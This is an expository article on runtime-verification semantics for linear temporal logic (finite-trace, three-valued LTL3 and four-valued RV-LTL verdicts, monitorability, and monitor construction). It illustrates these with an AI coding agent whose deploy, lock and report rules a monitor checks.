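# Four-valued and presumptive verdicts in runtime verification

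## How an unfinished run can be judged

Runtime verification checks a system against a formal rule while the system runs. A program called a monitor reads the run one step at a time and outputs a verdict after each step. Model checking, an older technique, works on a mathematical model of the system and must establish that every possible run of the model obeys the rule. A monitor checks only one run, and at any moment it has only the part that has happened so far.

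The rules usually come in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for specifying and verifying programs. LTL formulas describe infinite sequences of steps, but a monitor has only seen finitely many, and whether the run obeys the rule may depend on later ones. This makes "true" and "false" awkward as the only verdicts. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) argued that partial observations call for a third verdict, "inconclusive". A further refinement splits "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". These proposals build on two ways of evaluating a formula on an unfinished run. One treats the run as if it had just ended, and the other considers every way it could continue.

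### Traces and the operators of LTL

We describe a run using a fixed, finite set of atomic facts, such as "the agent deploys" or "a reviewer approves". A step is the set of these facts that hold at one moment. A trace is the sequence of steps observed so far, and a continuation is any sequence of further steps that could follow it. If u is a trace and w is a continuation, uw is u followed by w.

To the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), LTL adds operators that refer to time:

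- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ W ψ ("weak until"): like until, except that ψ need never come, in which case φ has to hold forever.

Let σ = a₁a₂a₃… be an infinite sequence of steps. The notation σ, i ⊨ φ means that φ holds at step i of σ.

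- σ, i ⊨ p, for an atomic fact p, if and only if p belongs to the set aᵢ.
- σ, i ⊨ ¬φ if and only if σ, i ⊨ φ does not hold.
- σ, i ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if and only if σ, i ⊨ φ and σ, i ⊨ ψ.
- σ, i ⊨ X φ if and only if σ, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ if and only if there is a k ≥ i with σ, k ⊨ ψ, and σ, j ⊨ φ for every j with i ≤ j < k.

The sequence satisfies φ when φ holds at step 1. The remaining operators are shorthand: F φ stands for true U φ, G φ for ¬F¬φ, and φ W ψ for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. Many papers use release, R, where others use weak until, W. φ R ψ stands for ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ), and ψ R (φ ∨ ψ) has the same meaning as φ W ψ, so the choice does not affect which properties can be expressed.

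The logic uses infinite sequences because computer scientists wanted it for systems that run forever. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010), for example, considers the computations of a nonterminating system. Infinite sequences also simplify the logic. Every step has a successor, so X true holds everywhere, and ¬X φ is equivalent to X ¬φ. Neither fact holds once a sequence can end, and this causes most of the complications below.

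### An agent with three rules

A small example will serve for all the verdict domains. An AI agent works on a shared code repository. Five facts matter: lock (the agent takes the repository's lock), unlock (it releases the lock), approve (a human reviewer approves the change), deploy (the agent puts the change into service) and report (it files a report of its work). Each fact is an event. In particular, lock holds only at the step in which the agent takes the lock, and not for as long as the agent keeps it. The agent has three rules:

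- P1 = ¬deploy W approve. The agent does not deploy before a reviewer has approved.
- P2 = G(lock → F unlock). Whenever the agent takes the lock, it later releases it.
- P3 = F report. The agent files a report at some point.

P1 needs the weak until. With the ordinary until, approval would be compulsory, and an agent that never deployed anything would break the rule if no reviewer ever turned up. (P1 is also a rather lenient rule. It permits a deployment in the same step as the approval, and one approval covers all later deployments.)

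The trace has five steps with one event in each: lock, approve, unlock, report, lock. The monitor outputs a verdict on each rule after every step.

### The run as if it were over

The finite-trace reading takes the observed trace for the whole run. Most of the definition carries over unchanged. For a trace u = a₁…aₙ the clauses for facts, "not" and "and" stay as they are, and in the clause for until the step k has to lie within the trace, so that i ≤ k ≤ n. Only "next" needs a decision, because step n has no successor. The usual solution is to have two operators:

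- u, i ⊨ X φ (strong next) if and only if i < n and u, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- u, i ⊨ Xʷ φ (weak next) if and only if i = n or u, i+1 ⊨ φ.

At the last step, the strong next X φ is false and the weak next Xʷ φ is true, whatever φ is. In *LeanLTL* (2025), Xʷ φ is equivalent to X φ ∨ ¬X true, meaning that either φ holds at the next step or there is no next step. The two operators are duals, so ¬X φ is equivalent to Xʷ ¬φ. On a finite trace, ¬X φ is no longer equivalent to X ¬φ, as *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) notes when it introduces the weak operator. The weak and strong views of truncated paths instead make one choice for all formulas, with the empty trace satisfying every formula under the weak view and none under the strong view.

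The pair of operators also fixes how "eventually" and "always" behave at the end of a trace. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, derive two unwinding rules:

- F φ is equivalent to φ ∨ X F φ.
- G φ is equivalent to φ ∧ Xʷ G φ.

If the trace ends before φ has held, the strong next in the first rule makes F φ ("eventually φ") false. If φ has held throughout, the weak next in the second rule makes G φ ("always φ") true. Weak until follows the same pattern. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) explains φ W ψ as requiring φ until ψ holds or until the end of time.

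Applied to the agent's trace, the finite-trace reading gives these verdicts:

| After step | Event | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lock | true | false | false |
| 2 | approve | true | false | false |
| 3 | unlock | true | true | false |
| 4 | report | true | true | true |
| 5 | lock | true | false | true |

P1 is true throughout because the agent never deploys. P2 is false at first because the agent has taken the lock and not released it. It becomes true when the agent releases the lock at step 3, and false again when the agent retakes it. P3 is false until the report arrives.

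Bauer and colleagues call the logic FLTL and credit it to a 1995 textbook by Zohar Manna and Pnueli; its other name, LTLf, goes back to a 2013 paper by De Giacomo and Vardi. The textbook credit is doubtful. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) points out that the book does not mention finite traces, although it is the standard citation, and that such logics appear in earlier papers that Pnueli co-wrote, such as one from 1985 with Lichtenstein and Zuck. FLTL has no verdict for the empty trace, while *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* admits the empty trace. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) still takes next and until as the only primitive temporal operators and derives the rest.

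A finite-trace verdict indicates whether a rule holds if the run stops here, but not whether the verdict will last. P1 is true after both step 1 and step 2, but a deployment after step 1 would break the rule, while nothing can break it after step 2 because the approval has come. P3 is false after step 1, but the agent can fix that by filing a report. If the agent had opened the run with a deployment, P1 would also have been false, and no later step could have repaired it. Two verdicts cannot distinguish these cases. Bauer and colleagues note that every two-valued semantics has this defect, since each must output true or false even for formulas whose outcome is still open.

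*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) makes a more fundamental version of the objection. It distinguishes completed traces, which are whole runs that happen to be short, from partial traces, which are the beginnings of longer runs. Finite-trace logic is about completed traces, but a monitor in mid-run has only a partial one. The objection seems right for a server that never shuts down, because the finite-trace verdict is about a run that will not occur. It is less clearly right for a system that may stop after any step, since "if the run stops here" then describes something that can happen.

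### Every way the run could go on

The anticipatory reading keeps the infinite sequences and treats the trace as the beginning of an unknown one. Its usual name is LTL₃, for its three verdicts. For a trace u and a formula φ:

- the verdict is true (⊤) if uw satisfies φ for every infinite continuation w;
- the verdict is false (⊥) if uw violates φ for every infinite continuation w;
- otherwise the verdict is inconclusive, written ?.

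The continuations include all infinite sequences of steps, even those the system could never produce. "Satisfies" has its ordinary LTL meaning, so the definition doesn't need two kinds of next operator. A monitor of this kind never outputs a verdict that a continuation could overturn (impartiality), and it outputs true or false as soon as all continuations agree (anticipation).

The verdicts of LTL₃ match an older classification of finite traces. Kupferman and Vardi call a finite trace a bad prefix for a formula if no infinite extension of it satisfies the formula, and a good prefix if every infinite extension does. LTL₃ outputs false on exactly the bad prefixes, true on exactly the good ones, and ? on the rest. Any finite extension of a bad prefix is also bad, and the same holds for good prefixes, so a true or false verdict never changes as the trace grows.

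Kupferman and Vardi use these notions to classify the rules. A formula expresses a safety property if every infinite sequence that violates it has a bad prefix. It expresses a co-safety property, or guarantee, if every infinite sequence that satisfies it has a good prefix. P1 is a safety property because a deployment without an approval in the same or an earlier step completes a bad prefix. It also has good prefixes, those in which the approval comes in time, but it is not a co-safety property because a sequence with neither approval nor deployment satisfies it without having a good prefix. P3 has no bad prefixes, and it is a co-safety property because a prefix is good as soon as it contains a report.

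On the same five steps the anticipatory reading gives:

| After step | Event | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lock | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | approve | true | ? | ? |
| 3 | unlock | true | ? | ? |
| 4 | report | true | ? | true |
| 5 | lock | true | ? | true |

The change in P1 at step 2, which the finite-trace reading could not show, is now visible. But the verdicts no longer show whether the run is currently in order. In the first row, after step 1, all three rules get the inconclusive verdict ?, although the agent has done nothing wrong under P1 and still has a lock to release under P2 and a report to file under P3.

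LTL₃ also has no way to register that a run has ended. Its verdicts rely on the assumption that another step always comes. If the agent stops for good after step 3 without a report, the verdict on P3 remains ?. Amjad and colleagues discuss work by Aceto and others on semantics that allow both finite and infinite runs. Under these semantics, a monitor cannot assume that another step will come, and fewer properties allow a settled verdict.

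Because of this assumption, the two readings can contradict each other. On a trace of one step, for example, the formula X true is false under the finite-trace reading, since there is no second step, but true under LTL₃, since every infinite continuation has one. This can happen only with formulas that contain a next operator. For a formula without one, the finite-trace verdict equals the ordinary LTL verdict on the infinite sequence in which the last observed step repeats forever. (From step n onwards all remainders of that sequence are identical, so an until that comes true after step n already comes true at step n.) That sequence is one of the continuations covered by LTL₃, so if all continuations give the same verdict, the finite-trace reading gives it too. P1, P2 and P3 contain no next, so the two readings never give them opposite settled verdicts.

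Anticipation can require a lot of computation. Kupferman and Vardi discuss the formula G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)). A single step without p is already a bad prefix, because the formula then requires both q and ¬q at the next step. To report the violation immediately, a monitor has to work out that X q ∧ X ¬q is impossible; a monitor that waits for the next step reports it late. This is hard in general. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) states that evaluating LTL₃ on a trace is PSPACE-complete, which means that no efficient algorithm for it is known. For a fragment of LTL, the paper proposes a three-valued semantics that can be evaluated in polynomial time, but its verdicts no longer identify tautologies and contradictions.

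### Verdicts as a lattice

A monitor for "P1 and P3" needs a rule for combining two verdicts, and a monitor for "not P2" needs a rule for negating one. Bauer and colleagues therefore require the verdicts to form a particular kind of lattice.

A lattice is a partially ordered set in which any two elements x and y have a greatest lower bound, the meet x ⊓ y, and a least upper bound, the join x ⊔ y. In this setting, x ⊑ y means that y is at least as close to true as x. Meet interprets "and" and join interprets "or". A finite lattice has a least element, ⊥, and a greatest, ⊤. To interpret "not", every element x needs a complement x̄ such that the complement of x̄ is x, and if x ⊑ y then ȳ ⊑ x̄. A distributive lattice with such complements is a de Morgan lattice. Bauer and colleagues call any finite de Morgan lattice a truth domain.

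Leucker's *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification* gives the standard examples of truth domains. The two-valued domain has ⊥ ⊏ ⊤, each the complement of the other. The three-valued domain adds ? between them, giving ⊥ ⊏ ? ⊏ ⊤, and ? is its own complement. Both domains are chains, so the meet of two verdicts is the lower one and the join is the higher. After step 4, the agent's rules have the anticipatory verdicts true, ? and true, so their meet is ?. The finite-trace verdicts are all true, so their meet is true.

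The two-valued domain is a Boolean lattice because x ⊔ x̄ is always ⊤. In the three-valued domain, ? is its own complement, and ? ⊔ ? is only ?. A monitor that outputs ? on P2 therefore also outputs ? on ¬P2, so the verdict after step 5 would be the same if someone had negated the rule by mistake.

The lattice supplies an operation for "or", the join, but it does not always produce the LTL₃ verdict. Before the first step, the bare fact deploy and its negation ¬deploy both have the verdict ?, so the join of their verdicts is also ?. Yet LTL₃ correctly gives deploy ∨ ¬deploy the verdict true, because it is a tautology. Bauer and colleagues concluded that one cannot define LTL₃ inductively, that is, by computing the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad and colleagues strengthen the argument with two disjunctions, restated here in terms of the agent. On the empty trace,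 F deploy ∨ F ¬deploy is true, while F deploy ∨ F ¬approve is ?. The parts of both disjunctions all have the verdict ?, so no table for "or" can return both results.

Amjad and colleagues then show that the impossibility is narrower than it looks. Instead of a verdict, they assign each formula two sets of traces, those sufficient to establish it and those sufficient to refute it, and they build the sets for a compound formula from the sets for its parts. The "or" case needs a modified union. Suppose every possible step is either A or B, and take the set of traces that begin with A and the set of traces that begin with B. The empty trace is in neither set, but any next step will put it in one of them. The modified union includes every trace that must end up in one of the two sets however it continues. A machine-checked proof in the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant confirms that the result coincides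 with LTL₃. The inductive definition therefore works with these sets, but a monitor that keeps only the current verdicts on the parts still lacks the information it needs. Amjad and colleagues also conclude from their construction that the third verdict, ?, is a placeholder for a missing truth value rather than a truth value itself.

### Why no finite trace settles P2

Every entry in the P2 column of the anticipatory table is a question mark, and adding more steps would not change this. Any finite trace u has one continuation that violates P2 and another that satisfies it. If the agent takes the lock at every later step and never releases it, the sequence contains a lock with no later unlock, so P2 fails. If the agent instead releases the lock at every later step and never takes it again, every lock in the sequence has a later unlock, so P2 holds. The trace u is therefore neither a bad prefix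 nor a good one, and its verdict is ?.

The cause is how the operators nest. No finite trace can confirm the outer "always", because the agent may take the lock again later, and none can refute the inner "eventually", because a missing release may still come. Computer scientists call this pattern request/acknowledge, written G(r → F a), and Bauer and colleagues chose it as their motivating example because it is so common in practice.

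An ugly prefix is a finite trace that no finite extension can turn into a good or a bad prefix, so no settled verdict is reachable from it. A trace with the verdict ? is not necessarily ugly. After step 1 the verdict on P1 is ?, but an approval would complete a good prefix and a deployment a bad one. For P2, every trace is ugly. Bauer and colleagues call a property monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, so P1 and P3 are monitorable and P2 is not. Amjad and colleagues compare this definition with a weaker one, often attributed to Pnueli and Zaks, which requires only that the property have at least one good or bad prefix. P2 is not monitorable under that definition either.

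With a time limit, a finite run can violate the rule. Suppose the agent has to release the lock within three steps: G(lock → (unlock ∨ X unlock ∨ XX unlock ∨ XXX unlock)). When this formula is written with negations only in front of atomic facts, its only temporal operators are "always" and "next". Kupferman and Vardi cite a result of Sistla's that every formula of that kind is a safety property. If the agent takes the lock and hasn't released it by the third step afterward, the run so far is a bad prefix, and LTL₃ outputs false. But somebody has to choose the limit, and an agent that needs four steps for a legitimate change would break this rule.

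Amjad and colleagues conclude that no monitor will ever be useful for the request/acknowledge property, which follows if a monitor may output only verdicts that nothing can overturn. Someone supervising the agent would still want to know that the lock is free after step 4 and not free after step 5. The finite-trace reading gives true after step 4 and false after step 5, but it does not mark either verdict as provisional. RV-LTL, the four-valued semantics of Bauer and colleagues, uses the finite-trace reading to split the ? verdict of LTL₃ in two.

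## RV-LTL: four verdicts from two readings

A monitor that outputs ? on P2 forever is not much help. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) indicates how often this problem arises, reporting that 44% of the LTL formulas Bauer and colleagues used in their experiments are not monitorable under LTL₃.

*The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, a two-page workshop abstract by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), proposed splitting ? into "possibly true" and "possibly false". Their full paper, published under the same title that year, named the logic RV-LTL. The abstract had called it FLTL, a name now used for the two-valued finite-trace logic. The 2008 report replaced "possibly" with "presumably", and the journal version, *Comparing LTL Semantics for Runtime Verification* (2010), kept the new word. "Presumably" is the better word because both outcomes are possible whenever the verdict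 is open. The abstract mentions a monitoring tool, the Temporal Rover, that already seemed to work with four verdicts, but its LTL had no published formal semantics.

### The four maxims

The case for four verdicts rests on four requirements, which Bauer and colleagues call maxims. Write [u ⊨ φ] for the verdict on φ after the trace u. A tautology is a formula that every infinite sequence satisfies. In the 2008 report, Bauer and colleagues state the maxims as follows:

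- **Existential next.** If [u ⊨ X φ] = ⊤, then either u has a second step and φ gets ⊤ on the part of u that starts there, or u has only one step and φ is a tautology.
- **Complementation by negation.** [u ⊨ ¬φ] is the complement of [u ⊨ φ], and the two verdicts differ.
- **Impartiality.** If [u ⊨ φ] = ⊤, then uw satisfies φ for every infinite continuation w. If [u ⊨ φ] = ⊥, then uw violates φ for every such w.
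- **Anticipation.** If uw satisfies φ for every infinite continuation w, then [u ⊨ φ] = ⊤. If uw violates φ for every such w, then [u ⊨ φ] = ⊥.

Existential next and complementation keep "next" and "not" close to their ordinary LTL meaning. Impartiality and anticipation are converses, and together they require the verdict to be ⊤ on exactly the good prefixes and ⊥ on exactly the bad ones. A semantics that meets both therefore agrees with LTL₃ wherever LTL₃ outputs ⊤ or ⊥, and the only choice left is what to output in place of the ? verdict.

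No two-valued semantics can be impartial. After a one-step trace, for example, the formula X deploy may turn out true or false, depending on whether the agent deploys at the second step. Either verdict would be premature, but a two-valued semantics has to output one of them.

### Where FLTL and LTL₃ fall short

FLTL satisfies the existential next requirement because its strong next is false whenever the trace has no further step. It also satisfies complementation, because true and false are different and each is the complement of the other. It fails impartiality, as every two-valued semantics must. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) illustrates this failure with `G p` ("always p"). Under the finite-trace reading, `G p` is true on a one-step trace where p holds, although p may fail at the next step. FLTL also fails anticipation, because the tautology `X true` evaluates to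 false on a one-step trace.

On a one-step trace, X p and ¬X p are both false under the strong view of truncated paths and both true under the weak view, so neither view satisfies complementation.

LTL₃ is impartial and anticipatory by definition. It violates one of the other two maxims, but the 2007 paper and the 2008 report differ on which one.

In the 2007 paper, Bauer and colleagues require X φ to mean that a next step exists and satisfies φ. They state this maxim, existential next, without an exemption, and conclude that LTL₃ can't meet it because it has only one next operator. For example, LTL₃ gives X true the verdict ⊤ after one step, before a second has appeared. Anticipation requires this verdict, so no semantics could meet both maxims as the 2007 paper words them. RV-LTL also gives X true the verdict ⊤ here. The 2008 report exempts tautologies, which removes the conflict, and LTL₃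 then meets existential next.

The complementation requirement changed in the opposite direction. In 2007 it required only that a formula and its negation get complementary verdicts, which LTL₃ satisfied because ? is its own complement. The 2008 report adds that the two verdicts must differ, so LTL₃ no longer meets the requirement. For example, before the agent has filed a report, P3 and ¬P3 both get ?.

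This addition makes a fourth verdict necessary. If the outcome of φ is open, so is the outcome of ¬φ, and by impartiality neither formula can receive ⊤ or ⊥. By complementation their verdicts must also differ, so the domain needs at least two verdicts besides ⊤ and ⊥. Without the new clause, a monitor for P2 and a monitor for ¬P2 may produce identical output on every trace, so the clause has a practical purpose even if it was tailored to exclude ?.

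### Splitting the inconclusive verdict

RV-LTL takes its settled verdicts from LTL₃ and consults FLTL only when LTL₃ outputs ?. For a trace u with at least one step:

- [u ⊨ φ] = ⊤ if LTL₃ gives φ the verdict ⊤ on u;
- [u ⊨ φ] = ⊥ if LTL₃ gives φ the verdict ⊥ on u;
- [u ⊨ φ] = ⊤p, presumably true, if LTL₃ gives ? and φ is true on u under the finite-trace reading;
- [u ⊨ φ] = ⊥p, presumably false, if LTL₃ gives ? and φ is false on u under the finite-trace reading.

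FLTL has two next operators, X and the weak next Xʷ, while LTL₃ has only X. To evaluate a formula under LTL₃, we replace Xʷ with X, since the two have the same meaning on infinite sequences. If the LTL₃ verdict is inconclusive at the last step of a trace, RV-LTL assigns ⊥p to X φ and ⊤p to Xʷ φ.

The verdicts form the chain ⊥ ⊏ ⊥p ⊏ ⊤p ⊏ ⊤. The complement of ⊤ is ⊥ and the complement of ⊤p is ⊥p, so no verdict is its own complement. The chain is a truth domain but not Boolean, because ⊥p ⊔ ⊤p is ⊤p rather than ⊤.

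A short proof shows that RV-LTL meets the maxims of the 2008 report:

- Impartiality and anticipation hold because RV-LTL outputs ⊤ and ⊥ in exactly the same cases as LTL₃.
- For complementation, suppose first that φ has a settled verdict. If every continuation satisfies φ, then every continuation violates ¬φ, and the other way round, so φ and ¬φ get ⊤ and ⊥ in some order. If φ is open, so is ¬φ. FLTL makes one of them true and the other false, and they get ⊤p and ⊥p in some order.
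- For existential next, suppose that X φ gets ⊤ on u, so that every continuation of u satisfies X φ. If u has a second step, every continuation of the trace from that step onward satisfies φ, and φ gets ⊤ there. If u has one step, the continuation can be any infinite sequence at all, so φ is a tautology.

The proof for complementation uses only the fact that FLTL assigns opposite values to φ and ¬φ, so all four maxims would still hold if the definition swapped ⊤p and ⊥p throughout. The maxims therefore determine how many verdicts a monitor needs, but they can't justify how RV-LTL assigns the two new ones.

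That justification comes from request/acknowledge. If the trace ends with an acknowledgement, Bauer and colleagues argue, all past requests have had their answer and only future ones can cause trouble, so the verdict should lean towards true. If it ends with an unanswered request, something still has to happen, so it should lean towards false. The unwinding rules for F and G show that FLTL behaves in this way. The formula G(r → F a) unwinds to

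(¬r ∨ a ∨ X F a) ∧ Xʷ G(r → F a).

At the last step, the weak next makes the right-hand part true and the strong next makes X F a false. This leaves ¬r ∨ a, so a request in the last step must be acknowledged in that step. For an earlier request, X F a is true only if an acknowledgement comes before the trace ends. The verdict is therefore ⊥p if a request is still unacknowledged and ⊤p otherwise.

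"Presumably" still suggests a forecast, as does the abstract of the 2008 report, which describes systems that will presumably conform to or violate the property "once the system has stabilised". This phrase can have an exact meaning for a formula without a next operator, because the finite-trace verdict is the LTL verdict on the trace with its last step repeated forever. The presumption is therefore correct if the system does repeat its current step forever. In general, however, nothing makes that continuation more likely than another, and on some infinite runs the presumptive verdict is wrong at every step. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) calls the same two verdicts "currently true" and "currently false", which is closer to the definition. Amjad and colleagues also note that a presumptive answer applies only if execution stops at that point.

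RV-LTL is also called LTL₄. *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (2014) defines it without mentioning LTL₃. The verdict is ⊤p if the finite-trace reading is true and some infinite continuation violates φ, and ⊥p if the finite-trace reading is false and some infinite continuation satisfies φ. This is equivalent to the original definition for formulas without a next operator, but the clauses can overlap for formulas with one. For example, on a one-step trace, X true satisfies the clause for ⊤ because every continuation has a second step, and it also satisfies the clause for ⊥p because FLTL makes it false. The clauses give the RV-LTL verdict only if one reads them in order and stops at the first that applies.

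### The agent's rules under RV-LTL

On the agent's five steps, the RV-LTL verdicts are:

| After step | Event | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lock | ⊤p | ⊥p | ⊥p |
| 2 | approve | ⊤ | ⊥p | ⊥p |
| 3 | unlock | ⊤ | ⊤p | ⊥p |
| 4 | report | ⊤ | ⊤p | ⊤ |
| 5 | lock | ⊤ | ⊥p | ⊤ |

After step 1, LTL₃ gave all three rules the same verdict. RV-LTL separates P1, which the agent is keeping, from P2 and P3, which still require it to act. Unlike the finite-trace reading, RV-LTL also distinguishes final verdicts from presumptive ones. P1 moves from ⊤p to ⊤ when the approval arrives. If the agent had started the run with a deployment, P1 would have gone to ⊥ while P3 stood at ⊥p, so someone watching the monitor could tell a broken rule from an unfinished task.

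P2 never gets a settled verdict, but its entry now changes each time the agent takes or releases the lock. If someone had negated the rule by mistake, the monitor would output ⊤p after step 5 instead of ⊥p.

The split adds less for P1 and P3 than the table suggests, because P1 can never get ⊥p and P3 can never get ⊤p. Amjad and colleagues observe that a safety property can have only ⊤p as its presumptive verdict, and a co-safety property only ⊥p. Anyone who knows which of these two kinds of property the monitor is checking can therefore work out the presumptive verdict from the ? of LTL₃.

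The observation holds only for formulas without a next operator. Suppose such a safety formula is false on u under the finite-trace reading. Then repeating the last step of u forever violates it, and some finite number of repetitions already completes a bad prefix. Extra repetitions of a step never change the truth of a formula without "next", so u itself was a bad prefix and its verdict is ⊥, not ⊥p. The argument fails for formulas with a next operator. For example, the rule that the agent must release the lock within three steps is a safety property written with several nested X's. Right after the agent takes the lock, the outcome is open and every X in the formula is either false or leads to a false one, so RV-LTL gives ⊥p, which shows a pending obligation that the observation would lead one to miss.

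Both presumptive verdicts can also occur for a monitorable formula without "next". Amjad and colleagues take the example ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p from Bauer and colleagues. If only p has held at every step, G p is true under the finite-trace reading, so the verdict is ⊤p. If only q has held, G p has already failed and r hasn't occurred, so the verdict is ⊥p. In both cases, an r at the next step would make the formula true however the trace continued. Splitting the inconclusive verdict is therefore also useful for formulas that LTL₃ can eventually decide.

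### Equivalences that fail

Bauer and colleagues call a logic LTL compliant if two formulas equivalent in LTL always get the same verdict. RV-LTL is not compliant, whereas LTL₃ is, since it evaluates formulas only on infinite sequences.

In LTL, ¬X deploy and X ¬deploy are equivalent. On a one-step trace both are open. X deploy and X ¬deploy are both false under the finite-trace reading, so ¬X deploy gets ⊤p and X ¬deploy gets ⊥p. The usual unwinding of "always" causes the same problem. In LTL, G p can be rewritten as p ∧ X G p, but on a one-step trace where p holds, the original gets ⊤p and the rewritten formula gets ⊥p. The correct rewriting under RV-LTL is p ∧ Xʷ G p.

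This matters for tools that simplify a formula before building a monitor from it. A simplification that is correct in LTL preserves ⊤ and ⊥ but may turn ⊤p into ⊥p or the reverse. If neither formula contains a next operator, LTL equivalence is enough to preserve the presumptive verdicts too. The two formulas have the same truth value on the sequence in which the last step repeats forever, and that value decides between ⊤p and ⊥p.

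Many laws still hold even with "next", including the distributive and de Morgan laws. The formula φ ∨ ¬φ always gets ⊤, and ¬X φ is equivalent to Xʷ ¬φ. One can therefore still push every negation inward until it applies only to an atomic proposition, as many algorithms require.

### No recursion on the formula

As with LTL₃, one can't compute the RV-LTL verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Consider X p ∨ X ¬p on a one-step trace. p may or may not hold at the second step, so LTL₃ gives ? to both X p and X ¬p. The trace has no second step yet, so FLTL makes both false. Each part therefore gets ⊥p, and the join of the two is ⊥p. But every infinite continuation has a second step, where p either holds or doesn't, so the whole formula is a tautology and gets ⊤.

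One can't repair this with a different table for "or". If q is another atomic fact, the disjunction X p ∨ X q has parts with the same verdicts, but a different verdict as a whole:

| Formula, on a one-step trace | FLTL | LTL₃ | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| X p | false | ? | ⊥p |
| X ¬p | false | ? | ⊥p |
| X q | false | ? | ⊥p |
| X p ∨ X ¬p | false | true | ⊤ |
| X p ∨ X q | false | ? | ⊥p |

Any truth table for disjunction would have to return both ⊤ and ⊥p for the pair ⊥p, ⊥p. Yet the 2008 report lists minimal requirements that all the logics it compares share, and one is that the verdict on a disjunction is the join of the verdicts on its parts. The report requires this only for non-empty traces, but LTL₃ breaks the rule even on those. On a one-step trace, X p and X ¬p both get ?, while their disjunction gets ⊤.

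A monitor that combines the verdicts on the parts anyway errs in only one direction for each connective. For a disjunction, the join can be too low but never too high. If one part has a settled ⊤, so has the whole; if one part is open, the whole can't be ⊥; and if an open part is true under the finite-trace reading, so is the whole. For a conjunction, the meet can be too high but never too low. Suppose the agent has the rules F deploy and G ¬deploy, and has not deployed yet. Separate monitors output ⊥p and ⊤p, whose meet is ⊥p. No run can obey both rules, so the correct verdict on their conjunction is ⊥ from the start.

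The same difficulty appears in formula progression, which rewrites a formula after each step into what the rest of the run must satisfy. Amjad and colleagues point out that progression agrees with LTL₃ only if the simplifier recognises every tautology and contradiction. A simplifier that processes one moment at a time would not recognise X p ∨ X ¬p as a tautology until another step arrived.

Amjad and colleagues call RV-LTL an "ad-hoc layering" of LTL₃ on finite-trace logic. This describes the definition fairly, although the layering also makes the proofs of the maxims short. They believe their set-based construction for LTL₃ would extend to RV-LTL, with four sets of traces for each formula instead of two, but have not worked this out.

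### Before the first step

RV-LTL generally has no verdict for the empty trace. LTL₃ does, but when that verdict is ?, RV-LTL uses FLTL, which is undefined on the empty trace. So only formulas equivalent to true or false in LTL have an RV-LTL verdict before the first step.

A monitor still has to output a verdict when it starts. In the 2008 report, Bauer and colleagues have it output ⊤p for every formula that is neither a tautology nor a contradiction. This initial verdict is a convention and carries no information about the run. With it, P3 and ¬P3 both start at ⊤p, which violates complementation. If the first step contains no report, P3 drops to ⊥p even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

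### Building the monitor

The definition translates almost directly into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite set of states, including a start state, and each state has a fixed output. A transition function determines the next state from the current state and the observed step. RV-LTL needs one such machine for LTL₃ and one for FLTL.

Bauer and colleagues build the machine for LTL₃ in five stages:

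1. They translate φ into a Büchi automaton, and ¬φ into another. A Büchi automaton reads infinite sequences and may have several possible moves at each step. It accepts a sequence if some series of moves visits an accepting state infinitely often.
2. For each state of each automaton, they check whether the automaton would accept any sequence at all if it started there.
3. They make the states that pass this check the accepting states of an ordinary automaton for finite traces. The automaton for φ now accepts u exactly when some infinite continuation of u satisfies φ, and the automaton for ¬φ accepts u exactly when some infinite continuation violates φ.
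4. They make both automata deterministic with the power-set construction, in which each new state is a set of old states.
5. They run the two side by side. The output is ⊤ if the automaton for ¬φ rejects the trace, ⊥ if the automaton for φ rejects it, and ? if both accept.

The machine for FLTL takes less work to build. One constructs an automaton that accepts the finite traces on which φ is true, makes it deterministic, and sets the output to true in accepting states and false in the others.

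The RV-LTL monitor is the product of the LTL₃ machine and the FLTL machine. Its states are pairs (q, q′), with q from the LTL₃ machine and q′ from the FLTL machine, and both components move independently on each step. If q outputs ⊤ or ⊥, the pair outputs the same verdict. If q outputs ?, the pair outputs ⊤p when q′ outputs true and ⊥p when q′ outputs false.

For P2, the product machine has only two states. LTL₃ outputs ? on every trace, so its smallest machine has one state. The FLTL machine has two, "free" and "held", which record only whether a release is pending. The monitor starts in "free", with output ⊤p. It moves to "held", with output ⊥p, on any step that contains lock but not unlock, and returns to "free" on any step that contains unlock. All other steps leave the state unchanged. On the agent's trace it passes through held, held, free, free and held, which reproduces the P2 column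 of the table.

A comparison of P1 with an example from Bauer and colleagues shows what the FLTL component contributes. They monitor a C++ program with the rule ¬spawn U init: no thread may start before initialisation has finished. The LTL₃ machine has three states. It stays in a state with output ? until either event occurs, then moves permanently to ⊤ if initialisation came in time, or to ⊥ if a thread started too early. P1 has a machine of the same shape, with deploy for spawn and approve for init. Under RV-LTL the waiting state of P1 outputs ⊤p, because the weak until permits a run without approval, while a program that has started neither threads nor initialisation gets ⊥p, because the strong until makes initialisation compulsory. (The conventional ⊤p on the empty trace costs the C++ monitor one extra state.)

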